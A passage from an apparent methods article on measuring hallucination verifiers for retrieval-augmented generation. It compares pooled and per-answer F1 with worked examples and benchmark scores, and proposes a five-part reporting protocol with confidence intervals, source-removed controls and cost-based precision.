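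They acknowledge that the two are statistically tied. Their 95% confidence interval is about two points wide, and the five best published systems were within one point of each other. The leaderboard gives no intervals, so its ranking of the top systems is weak evidence of which is best.

### Pooled F1 and F1 averaged by answer

When verifiers mark spans, researchers can either calculate one F1 from the marked words in the whole test set, called pooled F1, or calculate F1 for each answer and average the results. If an answer has no unsupported words and the verifier marks none, its F1 is undefined, and researchers usually set it to 1.

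Suppose a test has ten answers. Eight are fully supported, and two contain ten unsupported words each. One verifier never marks anything. Another marks all twenty unsupported words, but also one supported word in each of four fully supported answers.

| Verifier | F1 averaged by answer | Pooled F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Marks nothing | 0.80 | 0 |
| Finds every error, with four false marks | 0.60 | 0.91 |

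*SHAM-Bench* scores a verifier on each answer and averages the scores, giving full marks when the verifier flags nothing in an answer that has no hallucinations. Most answers to RAGTruth's questions have none, so a verifier that never flagged anything would score 0.82 on them. Only LettuceDetect and Llama-2-13B, the two verifiers trained on RAGTruth, score higher. GPT-5-mini scores 0.603.

*SHAM-Bench* prefers F1 because correct words, though the large majority, can't dominate the score. Averaging F1 by answer undoes much of that advantage, because answers without errors can dominate the average. Among summaries by older models, those with errors dominate, because they make up 91% of the set. Most summaries in the set are a single sentence, so flagging every sentence would score about 0.91. The best verifier scored 0.906.

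Su and colleagues use pooled F1 to test RL4HS, although their training reward scores each answer separately. Both papers tested GPT-5-mini with reasoning on the same three tasks:

| RAGTruth task | *SHAM-Bench*, averaged by answer | Su and colleagues, pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.603 | 0.472 |
| Summaries | 0.541 | 0.439 |
| Data-to-text | 0.528 | 0.425 |

The prompts differed, and Su and colleagues counted characters while *SHAM-Bench* counted tokens, so averaging may not explain the whole gap. Either way, scores in one column aren't comparable with scores in the other.

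Pooled F1 is also flawed because long spans outweigh short ones. An invented paragraph of 100 words counts as much as twenty wrong figures of five words each. Short false marks also barely lower the score, even though the second verifier in the ten-answer example would have marked errors in half of the clean answers. The clearest solution is to report the share of clean answers left unmarked and, separately, the F1 on flawed answers.

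### A reporting protocol

A useful report on a verifier would contain five sets of results, because no single number is enough. It would also include the unit counted, the source of the threshold, confidence intervals, and the scores a verifier would get by accepting everything or by flagging everything.

1. **Recall for each class.** The share of unsupported claims caught and the share of supported claims passed are enough to calculate balanced accuracy, and precision at any prevalence. Hobbs and Hinson publish both for every dataset, which is how one can tell that their system and its component model behave so differently on RAGTruth.

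2. **Results by source length and type of error.** Only 12% of LLM-AggreFact's claims have a source of 800 words or more, and the 30-page contract has about 15,000. The average therefore says little about contracts. Types of error matter as much. In the tests by Demir and Canbaz, Llama 3.3 70B accepted 4% of contradicted claims and 49% of baseless ones. Their benchmark has twice as many contradicted claims, so its overall miss rate was 19%. With the proportions reversed, it would have been 34%.

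3. **Consistency on contrastive pairs.** A pair should count only if the verifier judges both versions correctly. When the claim stays the same and the source changes, a verifier that ignores the source gets no pairs right, while one that guesses at random gets 25%. Balanced accuracy is 50% for both. The mix of labels should also stay the same before and after the edit, as Seo and colleagues arranged for two of the three datasets in their negation test. Any change in the share of flagged claims then reflects the verifier and not the labels.

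4. **A control with the source removed.** The developer runs the verifier again with an empty source, or with one from another example. Its AUROC should fall to about 0.5. If it stays well above that, the verifier is picking up clues in the claims, like those that answer-only audits have found. Verdicts alone aren't enough for this control, because a verifier that flags everything when the source is empty may still use such clues when it isn't. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for verifiers of academic citations, includes a related check on its data. A classifier that saw only metadata did less than five points better than always choosing the more common label.

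5. **Precision at the expected prevalence, with the costs of errors.** Suppose 2% of claims about contracts are unsupported and a reviewer needs five minutes to check a flag. The verifier that catches 80% of errors and falsely flags 10% of sound claims raises 114 flags per 1,000 claims. Checking them takes nine and a half hours and finds 16 errors, or about 36 minutes per error. Checking all 1,000 claims at the same pace would take 83 hours and find 20 errors, or about four hours per error. A precision of 14% is therefore tolerable if a missed error costs the company more than 36 minutes of a reviewer's time, as a refund that the contract never promised almost certainly would.
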